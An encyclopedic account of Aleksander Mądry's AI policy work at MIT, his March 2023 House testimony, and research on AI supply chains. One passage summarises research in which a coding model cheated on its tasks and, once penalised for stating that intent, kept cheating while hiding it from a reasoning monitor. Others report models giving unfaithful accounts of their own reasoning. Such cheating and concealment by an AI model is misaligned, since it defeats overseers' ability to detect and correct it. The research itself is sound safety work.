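# Aleksander Mądry's AI policy work at MIT and his move to OpenAI, 2020 to 2023

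## Mądry's research and the MIT AI Policy Forum, 2020 to 2022

Aleksander Mądry is a computer scientist who studies why machine-learning models fail and how to make them dependable. He joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2015 and later became its Cadence Design Systems Professor of Computing. In the early 2020s he helped lead the AI Policy Forum, an MIT initiative to turn general principles about artificial intelligence into policy that governments and companies could use. In 2023 he testified to both houses of the US Congress and moved to OpenAI to lead its Preparedness team, whose task was to measure, forecast and reduce catastrophic risks from the company's models.

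According to the March 2020 MIT News profile *Doing machine learning the right way*, Mądry wrote his doctoral thesis at MIT on graph algorithms, spent a year at Microsoft Research New England, taught for three years at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, and took up machine learning only after he returned to MIT. People on campus were then excited about deep learning, which extracts patterns from data by passing it through many layers of computation. "It seemed to work, but no one actually understood how and why," he recalled.

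### Research on robustness

Much of his group's work concerned robustness, meaning how well a model keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data or when someone has chosen them to fool it. Martineau (2018), who interviewed him that December, similarly wrote that engineers have to make a system reliable in most situations and able to withstand outside interference.

Interference is possible because a model trained to tell cats from dogs in pictures learns whatever pixel patterns best separate the two groups, including some that mean nothing to people. Someone who finds those patterns can alter them so that the model classifies a picture as a dog, though people still see a cat. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and the change can be as small as the color of one pixel. In 2018 Mądry's group published an influential method for making models more resistant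 to such changes. For each training image, the computer searches for the small change that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to classify the altered image correctly.

Making an image classifier resistant to adversarial examples may reduce its accuracy on ordinary pictures, because the fragile patterns it learns to ignore also help it get those pictures right. *Machine Learning*, a Stats 385 course page on Mądry's research, lists two 2019 papers whose titles summarize the group's view: *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* and *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Mądry concluded that image classifiers with a reputation for superhuman skill had not solved the problem people thought they had solved.

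A model can also fail with no attacker about. Someone repaints an object, or the light changes, and a vision model trained on ordinary photographs no longer recognizes what it sees. Mądry led a project on this kind of shift in data from January 2021. As MIT CSAIL's *MIT Reports to the President 2020–2021* described it, the project, SynthBox, would use realistic computer graphics to build artificial scenes in which researchers could change the paint, the lighting or an obstruction at will. They could then find out which changes broke a model and repair it without collecting many new photographs. (CSAIL is MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The project belonged to its collaboration with Singapore's Defense Science and Technology Agency.)

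This research was closely connected to policy because companies were considering these models for uses such as medical diagnosis and driving. In MIT Better World's *Minimizing Risk* (2020), Mądry gave an example from hiring. Companies had expected résumé-screening software to be impartial, but one such tool rated being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school as the two best predictors of job performance. By March 2020 he was also joining discussions of how law might regulate machine learning. He thought people sometimes overestimated what the technology could do and sometimes underestimated the harm it might do to society.

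He and his colleagues founded the Center for Deployable Machine Learning to make models fit for such uses. According to the center's *Our Mission*, the aim was to build systems "safe, robust, and reliable enough" for confident use in the real world, and simple enough for people with no expertise in the field. Its exact founding date is unclear, but Mądry led it by January 2020, and in March 2020 MIT News described it as recent and as part of a larger MIT effort, the Quest for Intelligence. Its funders are also unclear. MIT CSAIL's long list of sponsors for 2020–2021, from the Department of Defense to BMW, covers the whole laboratory and assigns no money to the center. The center outlasted the policy forum, and in January 2026 it still had an entry among the laboratory's research centers, MIT CSAIL's *Center for Deployable Machine Learning (CDML)*.

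### The launch of the forum

MIT's provost, Martin Schmidt, and Daniel Huttenlocher, dean of its Schwarzman College of Computing, announced the AI Policy Forum in a letter to the university on October 19, 2020. The college had opened in 2019, and its *Impact Report 2020–2021* (2021) described it as the largest change at MIT in three-quarters of a century. Some of the forum's people had worked on AI policy before. According to MIT CSAIL's *AI Policy Forum*, MIT's Internet Policy Research Initiative had presented earlier efforts at the AI Policy Congress.

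The organizers of the MIT AI Policy Forum thought there were already enough statements of principle. Dozens of documents endorsed privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability, and Huttenlocher said in the forum's launch text that he did not want to write another. Such principles give officials little help when they conflict with other goals. In a health care example from the forum's *Frequently Asked Questions*, protecting patients' privacy may make a diagnostic model less accurate, and if people die as a result, somebody has to decide how much privacy to give up. Two principles can also conflict, as when a model that is easier to explain sorts people less fairly. The forum proposed to describe such trade-offs one field at a time, with the options open to policymakers and criteria for choosing among them. Mądry's research had encountered a similar trade-off, between robustness and accuracy,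 though there is no evidence that the forum took the idea from him.

The organizers planned a one-year process in which task forces, each led by an MIT researcher, would hold workshops for several months and then deliver reports. At the launch, The Tech's *Schwarzman College of Computing launches AI Policy Forum* listed five subjects: mobility, finance, health care, climate change and food supply. The forum soon dropped the last two. Regina Barzilay, who works on AI in medicine, and Daniel Weitzner, a former White House technology official, chaired the health care group. The MIT AI Policy Forum's *AI Policy Topics* gave the group a remit ranging from equity and data access to global health surveillance.

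The reports were to feed into an AI Policy Framework. The organizers first described it as an assessment tool that governments could use to gauge their own progress and choose practices suited to national priorities. The MIT AI Policy Forum's *About* page later described it as a "broad analytical toolkit" with information on each sector, a list of possible policy levers and an account of the trade-offs. Such a toolkit is easier to write than an assessment tool and doesn't require anyone to judge individual governments.

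Huttenlocher chaired the forum, and Mądry was one of three faculty leaders under him, with Asu Ozdaglar, who headed MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, and Luis Videgaray, a former finance and foreign minister of Mexico who taught at MIT's business school. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Q&A* (2022), published that May, described the three as "co-leading" the forum, while MIT News' *Q&A* four months later called them its "co-chairs." Mądry also co-chaired the finance task force and sat in the leadership group, according to MIT AI Policy Forum's *People* page. He may not have been a co-lead from the beginning, since MIT's notice for the first public event, in May 2021, identified Huttenlocher as chair and Mądry only as a professor of computer science.

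No document shows a formal tie between the forum and the Center for Deployable Machine Learning. The college convened the forum, while the center was a research group within CSAIL and the Quest for Intelligence. Neither the forum's list of people nor the center's mission statement mentions the other body. CSAIL co-hosted the page that advertised the forum's first symposium, but as a whole laboratory rather than through the center. Mądry himself connected the two. *Dr. Aleksander Mądry, MIT*, the biography that accompanied his House testimony in March 2023, lists both of his positions without relating them.

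### Three events

The first AI Policy Forum Symposium was held online over two half-days, May 6 and 7, 2021. The program in MIT News' *MIT researchers* included Julie Bishop, a former foreign minister of Australia, Andrew Wyckoff of the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD), and Nat Beuse, a former chief federal safety regulator for self-driving cars who had joined a company that develops them. Mądry was among the MIT speakers. The notice announced preliminary recommendations on finance, mobility and health care but did not include them. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's later summary, *MIT AI Policy Forum*, also omits them and records only that participants debated three task forces' work in progress.

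A larger gathering of leaders was planned for the autumn of 2021, but the college's list of events has none for that season. The next meeting was a symposium on May 19, 2022, a year after the first. By then the European Union was working on its AI Act, China had advanced several regulations, and a US law to coordinate federal AI research had been in force for more than a year. Before the symposium, Videgaray said that any legislature had to choose between binding rules and voluntary guidelines, between one law for all sectors and a law for each, and between controlling the data that goes into a system and controlling the decisions that come out.

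The opening panel took up the same question of what makes a good AI law. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor at Harvard Law School, said governments had left early internet companies to regulate themselves, and the companies had struggled to balance their own interests against the public's. He thought representative government should take an active role early. But according to MIT News' *Exploring emerging topics in artificial intelligence policy*, he said regulation seemed to have only two phases, "too early to tell" and "too late to do anything about it." Most people would have put AI in the first. Zittrain concluded that if no middle period is coming, the early one might still call for some regulation. He did not say which rules would be safe to write while so much was unknown. Eva Kaili, a vice president of the European Parliament, offered the model of medicines, which Europeans trust because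 they know someone has checked them.

On his own panel, Mądry discussed the auditing of AI systems with Elham Tabassi of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Diane Lye of the bank Capital One and Renaud Vedel, who coordinated AI policy for the French government. The agenda, the MIT AI Policy Forum's *AI Policy Forum Symposium 2022*, described audits as widely agreed to belong at the core of regulation and raised the question of how to carry them out at scale. It listed outsourcing, a trend Mądry had singled out in an interview the week before, as a complication.

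The most detailed proposals of the day concerned health data. Marzyeh Ghassemi and David Sontag of MIT and Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, had run a series of expert sessions, called AIPF Health Wide Reach, on how researchers could get good clinical data without exposing patients. Each participant presented on a topic and had to propose a concrete policy for it. The group found that researchers needed more data and recommended that governments update their regulations to promote sharing. One way was to ease access to safe harbors, which protect an organization from liability if it follows a set procedure, such as the one for data stripped of identifying details in the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, the US health privacy law. The group also recommended more funding for private health institutions to curate datasets and fewer obstacles to research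 on data created by the federal government. Ghassemi argued that the steps for gaining access to publicly funded data should be easy to establish. On the ethics of sharing, the group asked only for a careful look at the existing principles, since no policy could satisfy all of them at once.

These recommendations are addressed to identifiable bodies and come closer than anything else in the forum's public record to what the founders had promised. They don't specify which clause of which regulation should change. The full report, which MIT said in June 2022 would appear soon, may have been meant to do that, but no published copy has been found.

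Mądry closed the symposium by describing a dream in which researchers, industry and policymakers would "really talk to each other, understand each other's concerns" and think about solutions together. He called this the forum's mission, although the 2020 letter and website had promised more than discussion.

The last event was the AI Policy Forum Summit, a free, all-day online conference on September 28, 2022. The speakers announced in insideHPC's *MIT AI Policy Forum Virtual Summit Sept. 28 to Explore Challenges* (2022) included the heads of UNESCO and the OECD, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Gary Gensler, chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Gensler warned of the risk when many financial firms build on one AI provider. Mądry moderated a conversation with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The panels listed in OODA Loop's *From AI Principles to AI Practice at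 a Global Scale* covered international agreements, consumer lending and social media reform. Of these topics, only lending was within the scope of one of the original task forces. MIT's summary describes the day as a dialogue and lists no recommendations from it.

Mądry described his general view of AI in an interview with MIT News before the summit. He said AI "isn't some natural, preordained phenomenon" but the result of design decisions made by the people who build it. Research can give them better options, he argued, but their choices also depend on incentives, which come largely from business. He said laws, regulations and industry standards could change those incentives, though he named no particular law or agency. He expected the rules to need continual revision as the technology improved, and he wanted governments to weigh the value of deploying AI as well as its pitfalls.

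### Results and end

The forum's founders said how they wanted it to be judged. On its website, which The Tech quoted in October 2020, they promised an effect on actual policy, measured by "clear action from governments and companies." The launch text set a softer standard, which was whether the forum had bridged the gap between technical experts and officials, turned agreement on principles into "actionable outcomes," and helped create the conditions for trust between people and machines.

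The forum has little to show on the first test. The college's retrospective page lists three events and no reports. The task forces on finance, mobility and health care were each supposed to deliver a report, but none of the three appears to be public. Neither version of the AI Policy Framework appears to be public either, and no government is on record as having used it. The closest link to official policy is *Artificial Intelligence and Economic and Financial Policymaking* (Videgaray, Aghion and colleagues), a December 2024 report to the G7 governments. Videgaray, one of the forum's leaders, chaired the panel of experts behind it, which shows that he had access to governments but not that he used the forum's work in advising them.

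Ozdaglar gave a reason for caution about this verdict when she said in 2022 that the forum worked "behind the scenes" with small groups and used the large events to give their ideas some visibility. Private advice may leave no trace, and a regulator who attended a workshop might have acted on it without saying so. But the forum asked to be judged by "clear action", so the possibility of unseen influence is not enough to support its case.

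The forum did better, at least in part, at the softer goal of bringing policymakers and AI experts together. Officials from standards bodies, financial regulators and the European Parliament spoke with people who build and study AI systems, and few university projects could have assembled such a group. It is unknown whether these conversations built trust, since the forum published no attempt to measure it.

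It is also unclear when the forum ended. The September 2022 summit is the last activity in the college's account, which describes the forum in the past tense and refers to its "tenure" but gives no end date. The March 2023 biography still listed Mądry's position as current. The forum's *News* page was still online in December 2026, showing a database error and two items, both about the summit.

MIT continued its policy work in another form in 2023, when the college and MIT's Washington office began to issue short briefs on AI governance, including papers on large language models, labels for AI-generated content and AI in schools. Huttenlocher and Ozdaglar wrote the main brief with David Goldston. It has a draft dated September 26, 2023 and a version dated November 28, and it proposes a framework only for the United States, whereas the forum had promised one for the world. Its two objectives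 are to maintain American leadership in AI and to achieve deployment that brings broad benefits, with attention to security, privacy, safety and shared prosperity (MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, 2023). Unlike the forum's task force reports, the briefs are public and have named authors. Mądry, who moved to OpenAI that year, is not listed as an author in MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *AI Policy Briefs*.

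## The House testimony of March 2023

On March 8, 2023, a little over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Mądry testified before the House Oversight subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation. It was the subcommittee's first hearing under Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, and the House's first on AI in that Congress. The Senate had held an AI hearing four hours earlier. According to the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023), Mace opened by calling for guidelines on AI and a clear legal framework to hold companies accountable, then said that ChatGPT had written her remarks.

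The House Oversight Committee's *Mace Announces Hearing Exploring Risks and Rewards Posed by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed Mądry first among the witnesses, as director of MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning. The other witnesses were Eric Schmidt, his guest at the forum's last summit and now chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that makes recommendations on American competitiveness; Scott Crowder, a vice president at IBM's quantum computing business; and Merve Hickok, chair of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research organization in Washington. CAIDP's *Advances in AI* (2023) lists Hickok as the minority witness, meaning that the Democrats chose her.

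The AI Policy Forum's other leaders helped Mądry with his testimony. In *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), he thanked Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Videgaray, along with David Goldston, Sarah Cen and Andrew Ilyas. In May, the blog Thoughts on AI Policy republished the testimony under the names of Cen, Ilyas, Mądry and Videgaray.

The statement made four points:

1. AI systems, especially those that people can direct in ordinary language, will become deeply integrated into the economy and society.
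2. These systems bring opportunities and risks, which policymakers must balance early and with care.
3. Thinking of AI as human can mislead the people who regulate it.
4. Policymakers need to watch the AI supply chain, in which many companies build on a few base models, because it affects reliability, regulation and the distribution of power.

### Adoption and risk

Mądry gave two reasons for the sudden popularity of tools like ChatGPT. One was ease of use, since anyone could tell the program to draft a memo about a hiring meeting, as they would tell an assistant. The other was scale. The tools worked on a simple, old principle in which the model takes a passage and produces a word that is likely to come next, based on similar passages in its training data. After "Once upon a time, in a land far far" it produces "away," and after a question about the capital of France it produces "Paris."

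The change was in the size of the models and their training data. He said a system like ChatGPT was trained on at least 160 times as much text as Wikipedia contains and had hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that a computer tunes to fit the data. Some estimates put the cost of developing and running ChatGPT at hundreds of millions of dollars, though he noted that no official figure existed. He expected the next generation of models to suggest experiments, materials and hypotheses to scientists, and to give every student a patient tutor. He also forecast wide adoption, which has since happened.

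His list of risks began with robustness, his own research subject. Language models had both weaknesses that his group had studied in image classifiers. They did badly on unfamiliar input, where they might "hallucinate," or make up an answer. They also did badly on input that only looked familiar. When asked whether a pound of feathers or two pounds of gold weighs more, ChatGPT replied that they weigh the same, probably because its training data contained the classic riddle many times. Users could also manipulate the models, and had already drawn threats and declarations of love from them with carefully worded requests. Mądry wrote that even experts understood the extent of these problems very poorly.

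The other risks Mądry described were social. Developers train language models on sources such as the discussion site Reddit, which contains a lot of offensive material. The models can repeat and even amplify the biases in that material, as well as those of their designers. They also help swindlers and propagandists by making fluent text easy to produce. He said people had already used AI to commit fraud, fake intimate images of former partners and produce mass disinformation. He called all these risks manageable and said that mitigating and monitoring them, for example through auditing, should have the highest priority.

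### The argument against treating AI as human

ChatGPT's mistakes matter more because they don't look like mistakes. Mądry reported that when the current version was asked how many countries have names starting with V, it answered that there were none, and when pressed said it was sure. People tend to believe such answers because they are well phrased, or to think they understand the "reasoning" behind them. He put the word in quotation marks because AI researchers disagreed about whether it applied. Schmidt gave his own example that day in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2023), which included a full opening statement that ChatGPT had written in his voice. He found it "remarkably convincing" though not perfectly accurate.

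Mądry then applied the point to law. Some laws require whoever makes a decision about a person, such as a lender who refuses credit, to explain it. An AI system that can hold a conversation will answer fluently if a regulator asks it for reasons, as one would ask a human decision-maker, but nothing ensures that its answer describes the computation behind the decision. A chatbot produces explanations as it produces any other text, by continuing the passage in front of it with likely words. A hiring system might reject an applicant because of her high school and then write that she lacked experience, since such explanations usually discuss experience. The employer could give her that explanation, but she still wouldn't know why she was rejected. Experts couldn't easily catch the error either, because they didn't know why ChatGPT generated what it did. Mądry therefore wanted a separate technical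 and legal framework for decisions made by AI, which he said researchers were still developing.

People don't always explain their own choices reliably either. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that the reasons people give are often confident but mistaken. Still, a court can cross-examine a loan officer, unlike a chatbot, and hold her responsible for a false answer.

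Later research supports Mądry's view of the explanations a model gives after the fact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

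Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which only partly removes the problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave models test questions containing hints to the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, did so 39% of the time.

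Reasoning that a model writes before it answers can still be useful evidence, because on a hard problem the model may need those steps to reach its answer. Mądry later published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) with Baker and other OpenAI researchers. They used one model to monitor the reasoning of another that was learning to do programming tasks. The monitor caught more cheating when it read the reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions, since the model often wrote that it meant to cheat. When the researchers penalized such thoughts in training, the model learned to keep cheating without writing them down. An investigator can therefore learn a lot from a model's reasoning, but a law can't treat it as a full account, especially if the developer has trained the model to sound acceptable.

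Mądry's premise that these tools are "simply pattern extractors" has held up less well. It was a fair summary of next-word prediction, but "simply" suggests that a model can do little more than recombine its training text. In July 2025 experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and AI systems have since proved results that had been open for decades. If these models extract patterns, the patterns include methods of proof that work on new problems. Developers also now train models by rewarding correct solutions, which goes beyond predicting the next word of existing text. The legal argument doesn't depend on the premise, however, because a model could excel at mathematics and still give a false account of why it preferred one job applicant to another.

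### Questions from the subcommittee

Mace asked Mądry whether AI could endanger humanity's existence or whether that was "just science fiction." Agreeing with Schmidt, he said he was not too worried about a "Terminator-style scenario" but feared something "more mundane but essentially very, very corrosive." He said algorithms already decided what people saw on social media, with aims that were neither transparent nor in line with society's, and companies were now developing generative models in the same way, to maximize profit and adoption. When Mace suggested that AI would greatly amplify the divisiveness of social media, Mądry said the comparison was justified. He also worried that children might trust ChatGPT instead of learning to reason.

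Mądry's answer to Mace did not mention disasters that people might cause with AI's help. Schmidt raised one a few minutes later, when he told the subcommittee that AI could be used to generate "lots of bad viruses." Mądry did respond to another of Schmidt's examples, a war that machines fight in a millisecond. He said he was "really worried" about it, but more worried about the preparations than the war itself, because nobody has good intuitions about how to make such fast systems safe. By the end of October he was leading a team at OpenAI devoted to catastrophic risks.

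The most important exchange was with Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. Congress had been very reluctant to regulate social media, Connolly said, and had let entrepreneurs in Silicon Valley make "massive decisions" about content and access without interference. Why should AI be any different? Mądry called regulation a very important tool but warned against using it prematurely, adding that even rushed rules might not keep up with the technology. He wanted the government to begin by questioning companies:

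- What are you doing, and why?
- What are the objectives of the algorithms you are developing?
- How will we know whether you are meeting them?
- How can we have some input into what they should be?

Mądry said the government also had to recognize that "you cannot abdicate AI to the big tech," because those companies, however capable, had different priorities. He was "extremely worried" if that did not change. Connolly replied that, given the record on social media, he "wouldn't bet the farm" on rapid federal regulation. Mądry said this was exactly his worry, and a reason to have the conversations that were possible now.

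Some reports made Mądry sound more eager for immediate rules than he did in his testimony. Courthouse News' *AI experts warn against abdicating regulation to Big Tech* reported that he had "implored Congress to move quickly" on boundaries for the technology. MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress* stayed closer to the transcript, describing his questions as a precursor to regulation.

Mądry wanted the government to adopt AI faster. He told Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts that agencies short of skilled people should apply AI to their own problems, because people learn it best that way. He added that they could take their skills back to civilian jobs after three to five years. He also helped lead a three-day MIT course on AI for national security leaders, half of which covered management and organization. He told Ro Khanna of California that senior officers were frustrated because bureaucracy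 had left the Defense Department "completely crippled" in adopting the technology. When Khanna asked about Silicon Valley, Mądry said it would do a great job but that the country should not leave a strategic technology to it alone.

After the hearing, Mace and Connolly each sent Mądry written questions. The printed record lists the questions but not his replies. On May 15 he published "Aleksander's Congressional Q&A" on the same blog as his testimony. The blog described the post as a selection from "the Q&A following" his appearance, which could mean either the oral exchange or the written one.

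### Hickok, Schmidt and the case for asking first

The witnesses wanted different things from Congress, and Mądry told the subcommittee that wide use of AI had already begun. The trade publication MeriTalk overstated the witnesses' agreement when it reported that they were unanimous on the need for guardrails before AI came into wide use.

Hickok answered no to the question in the hearing's title, whether the country was ready for a tech revolution. In *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hickok (2023) urged Congress to pass laws that would make algorithms more transparent, limit their bias and hold technology companies accountable. She thought a congressman's proposal for an agency to assess AI was a good place to start, and she wanted the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, to issue its overdue rules on how federal agencies use AI. Like Mądry, she favored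 more hearings, but she wanted members to hear from people falsely identified by facial recognition or denied credit or jobs by biased software. In her view, policymakers had already settled on fairness, accountability and transparency, and the remaining challenge was to put them into practice, much as the forum's founders had said in 2020.

Schmidt cared most about winning a competition with China, which he called a "national emergency." He said online platforms should know where content comes from, know who their users are, and publish their algorithms and abide by them. Beyond that, he trusted American companies and universities, with public money for basic research, to produce something close to what the country wanted. He thought Congress could then "work on the edges" where people misused it. Europe, he said, would lead in regulation "and, therefore, not lead in anything else." Crowder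 asked for investment in quantum computing and recommended that companies set up internal AI ethics boards.

Mądry's position was somewhere between Hickok's and Schmidt's. He had good reasons for asking questions first. Legislators knew little about what the companies were building, and a law written around the ChatGPT of March 2023 might soon have been out of date. His argument about explanations gives another reason, though he did not make the connection at the hearing. A hurried Congress might well have required chatbots to explain their decisions, which would have sounded strict but achieved little. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, later defended Congress's slowness on AI as "in some ways a feature, not a bug," arguing that good policy takes time.

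The weakness of his proposal was that it gave companies no reason to answer. He named no agency to ask the questions, no penalty for failing to answer and no point at which Congress should stop asking and legislate. Without such a point, "not yet" can last indefinitely, as Zittrain had warned at the forum's 2022 symposium. Hickok made the related objection in written testimony that waiting for harms to emerge may mean acting too late.

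So far, events have supported Connolly's doubt. Scientific American's *The White House Wants an AI Fast Lane* reported that in January 2026, almost three years after the hearing, the president's science adviser was still urging a single national rule book for AI. By then Congress had acted on one harm in Mądry's statement with the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

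### After the hearing

In his closing remarks, Connolly cited Mądry and Hickok as witnesses to the need for some federal intervention, and said that Congress might learn from Europe's rules, if only what to avoid. Mace said she hoped the hearing would be the first of a series, and it was. At the subcommittee's September 14, 2023 hearing, the House Oversight Committee's *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), Mace took up one of Hickok's complaints and demanded to know why OMB's guidance was two years late, according to the committee's *Federal Government Use of Artificial Intelligence Poses Promise, Peril*. OMB issued the guidance in March 2024, but President Biden had by then ordered it to do so, and no evidence shows that the subcommittee prompted it.

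Later hearings examined the administration's own policies, in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2023) in December 2023 and *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) in March 2024. Mace still chaired the subcommittee in September 2025, when Turner Lee addressed it on the future of AI (*Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, 2025).

Some members of Congress also became more willing to discuss the dangers Mace had asked about. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a June 2025 House hearing on China at which Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it's safe." William Timmons, who had asked about AI and jobs in 2023, joined a congressional roundtable in April 2026 where the discussion turned to existential fears, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's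 office.

No bill, agency rule or formal inquiry into AI companies has been traced to Mądry's testimony, and there is no record of the subcommittee asking any company the questions he listed. He testified before a Senate subcommittee on human rights that June.

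## The argument about AI supply chains, 2022 to 2026

Mądry had been raising the fourth point of his House testimony, about AI supply chains, since at least May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Critical questions in AI policy* (2022), he said that organizations using machine learning had begun to outsource model training as well as data collection, so several businesses might be behind one product. He asked who would be responsible when companies split the work this way, and who would handle risks at the "seams" between them. He also worried about "mono-cultures," in which many companies depend on the same few suppliers and one fault causes instability or discrimination in many places at once. He expected very large models to make these problems worse and named five such models, including two from China.

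That September, at the forum's summit, Gary Gensler of the Securities and Exchange Commission applied the same idea to finance. If many financial technology companies built on OpenAI, he said, the result would be a node "every bit as systemically relevant as maybe a stock exchange," according to the MIT AI Policy Forum's news page. He also said that "the crisis of 2027 or the crisis of 2034" might begin in predictive data analytics, according to Vereckey, in *SEC's Gary Gensler on how artificial intelligence is changing finance*. In a paper he co-wrote in 2020, which MIT Sloan summarized, Gensler had already warned that trading models might all adopt the same strategies, and compared the danger to the financial sector's reliance on three credit-rating agencies before 2008.

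Gensler nevertheless told the summit that finance needed no rules specific to AI because existing law protected investors and financial stability. He later pointed out a difficulty with that view. Regulators supervise types of institution, such as banks, and can overlook what the institutions have in common. CFO Dive reported him saying that, after a crisis, regulators might find that "everybody was relying on the same model."

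### The hiring tool

In his March 2023 testimony, Mądry explained the AI supply chain with the example of a company that wants AI to help it choose employees. The company would probably combine models from other firms instead of building the system itself. It might use one model that summarizes documents and another that transcribes speech. Those firms might have built on other companies' models, with a base model such as GPT perhaps at the start of the chain. He thought this made "perfect economic sense," because building a base model costs far too much for a company that only wants to hire people. By his count, more than 900 organizations were already using OpenAI's base models.

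If the base model underrates applicants from one high school because of an error in its data or training, every hiring tool built on it would probably inherit the flaw. A graduate whom one prejudiced manager turns away can usually apply elsewhere, but if most employers use tools with the same base model, she will face the same bias at most of the places she applies.

Mądry then imagined a case in which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces job discrimination law, found the company's hiring discriminatory. The fault might lie with the employer, the seller of the tool, the curator of its data or the developer of the base model. He did not say which of them should be liable. He warned that the system might fail "despite everyone involved fulfilling their duty of care." Such a failure is a serious problem for any law that depends on finding a careless party.

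An American court has since considered part of the question. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant sued the company that supplied employers' screening software, and in July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that the supplier had acted as the employers' agent. That theory covers the employers' direct supplier but leaves open whether a base-model developer that has never dealt with the employer could be liable.

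Mądry gave three reasons why AI suits layered deployment worse than ordinary software does. First, AI components are not modular, so connecting two systems can change how each behaves unpredictably. Second, different systems may learn from overlapping data without their buyers knowing. An employer might treat agreement between a résumé scorer and an interview scorer as confirmation when both learned from the same past hires and share the same mistakes. Third, AI systems come without performance guarantees because there is no reliable procedure for validating and auditing them, which makes it hard for companies to build dependable products on them.

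Ordinary software can spread a flaw as widely as a language model can. In December 2021, a single bug in Log4j, a free logging library, exposed a vast number of computer systems to attack. But programmers could find the faulty code and replace it, whereas a language model's bias against a high school doesn't come from a line of code.

### The essay series and parallel work

Mądry developed the argument in a series of blog essays with Videgaray and four computer scientists, Sarah Cen, Andrew Ilyas, Aspen Hopkins and Isabella Struckman. In the opening essay, in *On AI Deployment*, Cen, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) described two disputes among policymakers, over what AI could do and over whether it would help or harm society. They argued that AI's effects would depend largely on how companies deployed it, which neither dispute addressed.

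The listing on Thoughts on AI Policy names Mądry as an author of the first three essays and of a dataset of AI suppliers, all published in April and May 2023. He is not listed on the fourth essay, published in June, or the fifth, published in August, which contained three proposals for regulation. He moved to OpenAI, a supplier of base models, that year, but the listing gives no reason for his absence. He was again an author of a later post on the difference between supply chains and value chains.

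The fourth essay, *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI* (Cen, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023), was the most specific about what a dominant supplier could do. It could raise prices until it captured its customers' profits, favor some customers over others, or launch its own products to compete with theirs. It could also change a model without warning and break the products built on it, or withdraw the model, as OpenAI had done with its programming model Codex. It could push legal liability onto customers through terms of service they had no power to negotiate. The essay advised regulators to monitor all these practices and antitrust authorities to be skeptical when an upstream company wanted to buy a downstream one.

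Other researchers had made parts of the argument earlier or were working on them at the same time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report that Mądry cited in his testimony, warned that adapted models inherit the defects of the model they are built on. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that employers who all adopt the same screening algorithm can make worse hires overall, even if it is more accurate than the method each would otherwise have used.

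David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Many of the engineers thought questions about harm fell outside their part of the work. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), argued that each company can see only a short distance along the chain, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account for the whole. Mądry's group cited both papers and set out to study how a supply chain affects the behavior of the models themselves, which neither paper had examined.

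### Supply chains as graphs

The result was *AI Supply Chains*, an October 2025 conference paper by Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, with Mądry as last author. It represents a supply chain as a directed graph. Each node, or point, is a model or dataset, and each edge, or arrow, runs from one component to another made from it.

Take a company that makes a tool for summarizing doctors' visits. Its supplier trained a base model on a large dataset of text, and the company then fine-tuned that model, meaning it trained it further, on records from a hospital. The graph has four nodes and three edges:

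- text dataset → base model
- base model → summarizing tool
- hospital records → summarizing tool

The tool's parents are the base model and the hospital records. Its ancestors are all the nodes with a path of arrows leading to it, so they also include the text dataset.

The graph allows precise definitions of some of the worries in the testimony. Suppose some of the hospital's records were also in the text dataset. The graph then has a fourth arrow, from the text dataset to the hospital records, which the company can't see because it knows only the tool's parents. The tool may be overconfident about the repeated cases, and the company has no reason to check. Hopkins and colleagues define hidden interactions as those between ancestors too many steps away for the developer to see. They call control dispersed when an upstream change alters a product in a way that its developer cannot reverse.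 A loop in the graph represents feedback, as when a model writes articles that its developer later uses to train the next version.

Mądry had told Congress that AI is not modular because joining two systems changes them unpredictably. The paper uses a narrower definition. It calls a chain non-modular when different sets of components could have produced the same final behavior, so nobody can work back from the product to the component at fault. This definition bears more directly on who should be liable.

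### Explanations that lose accuracy

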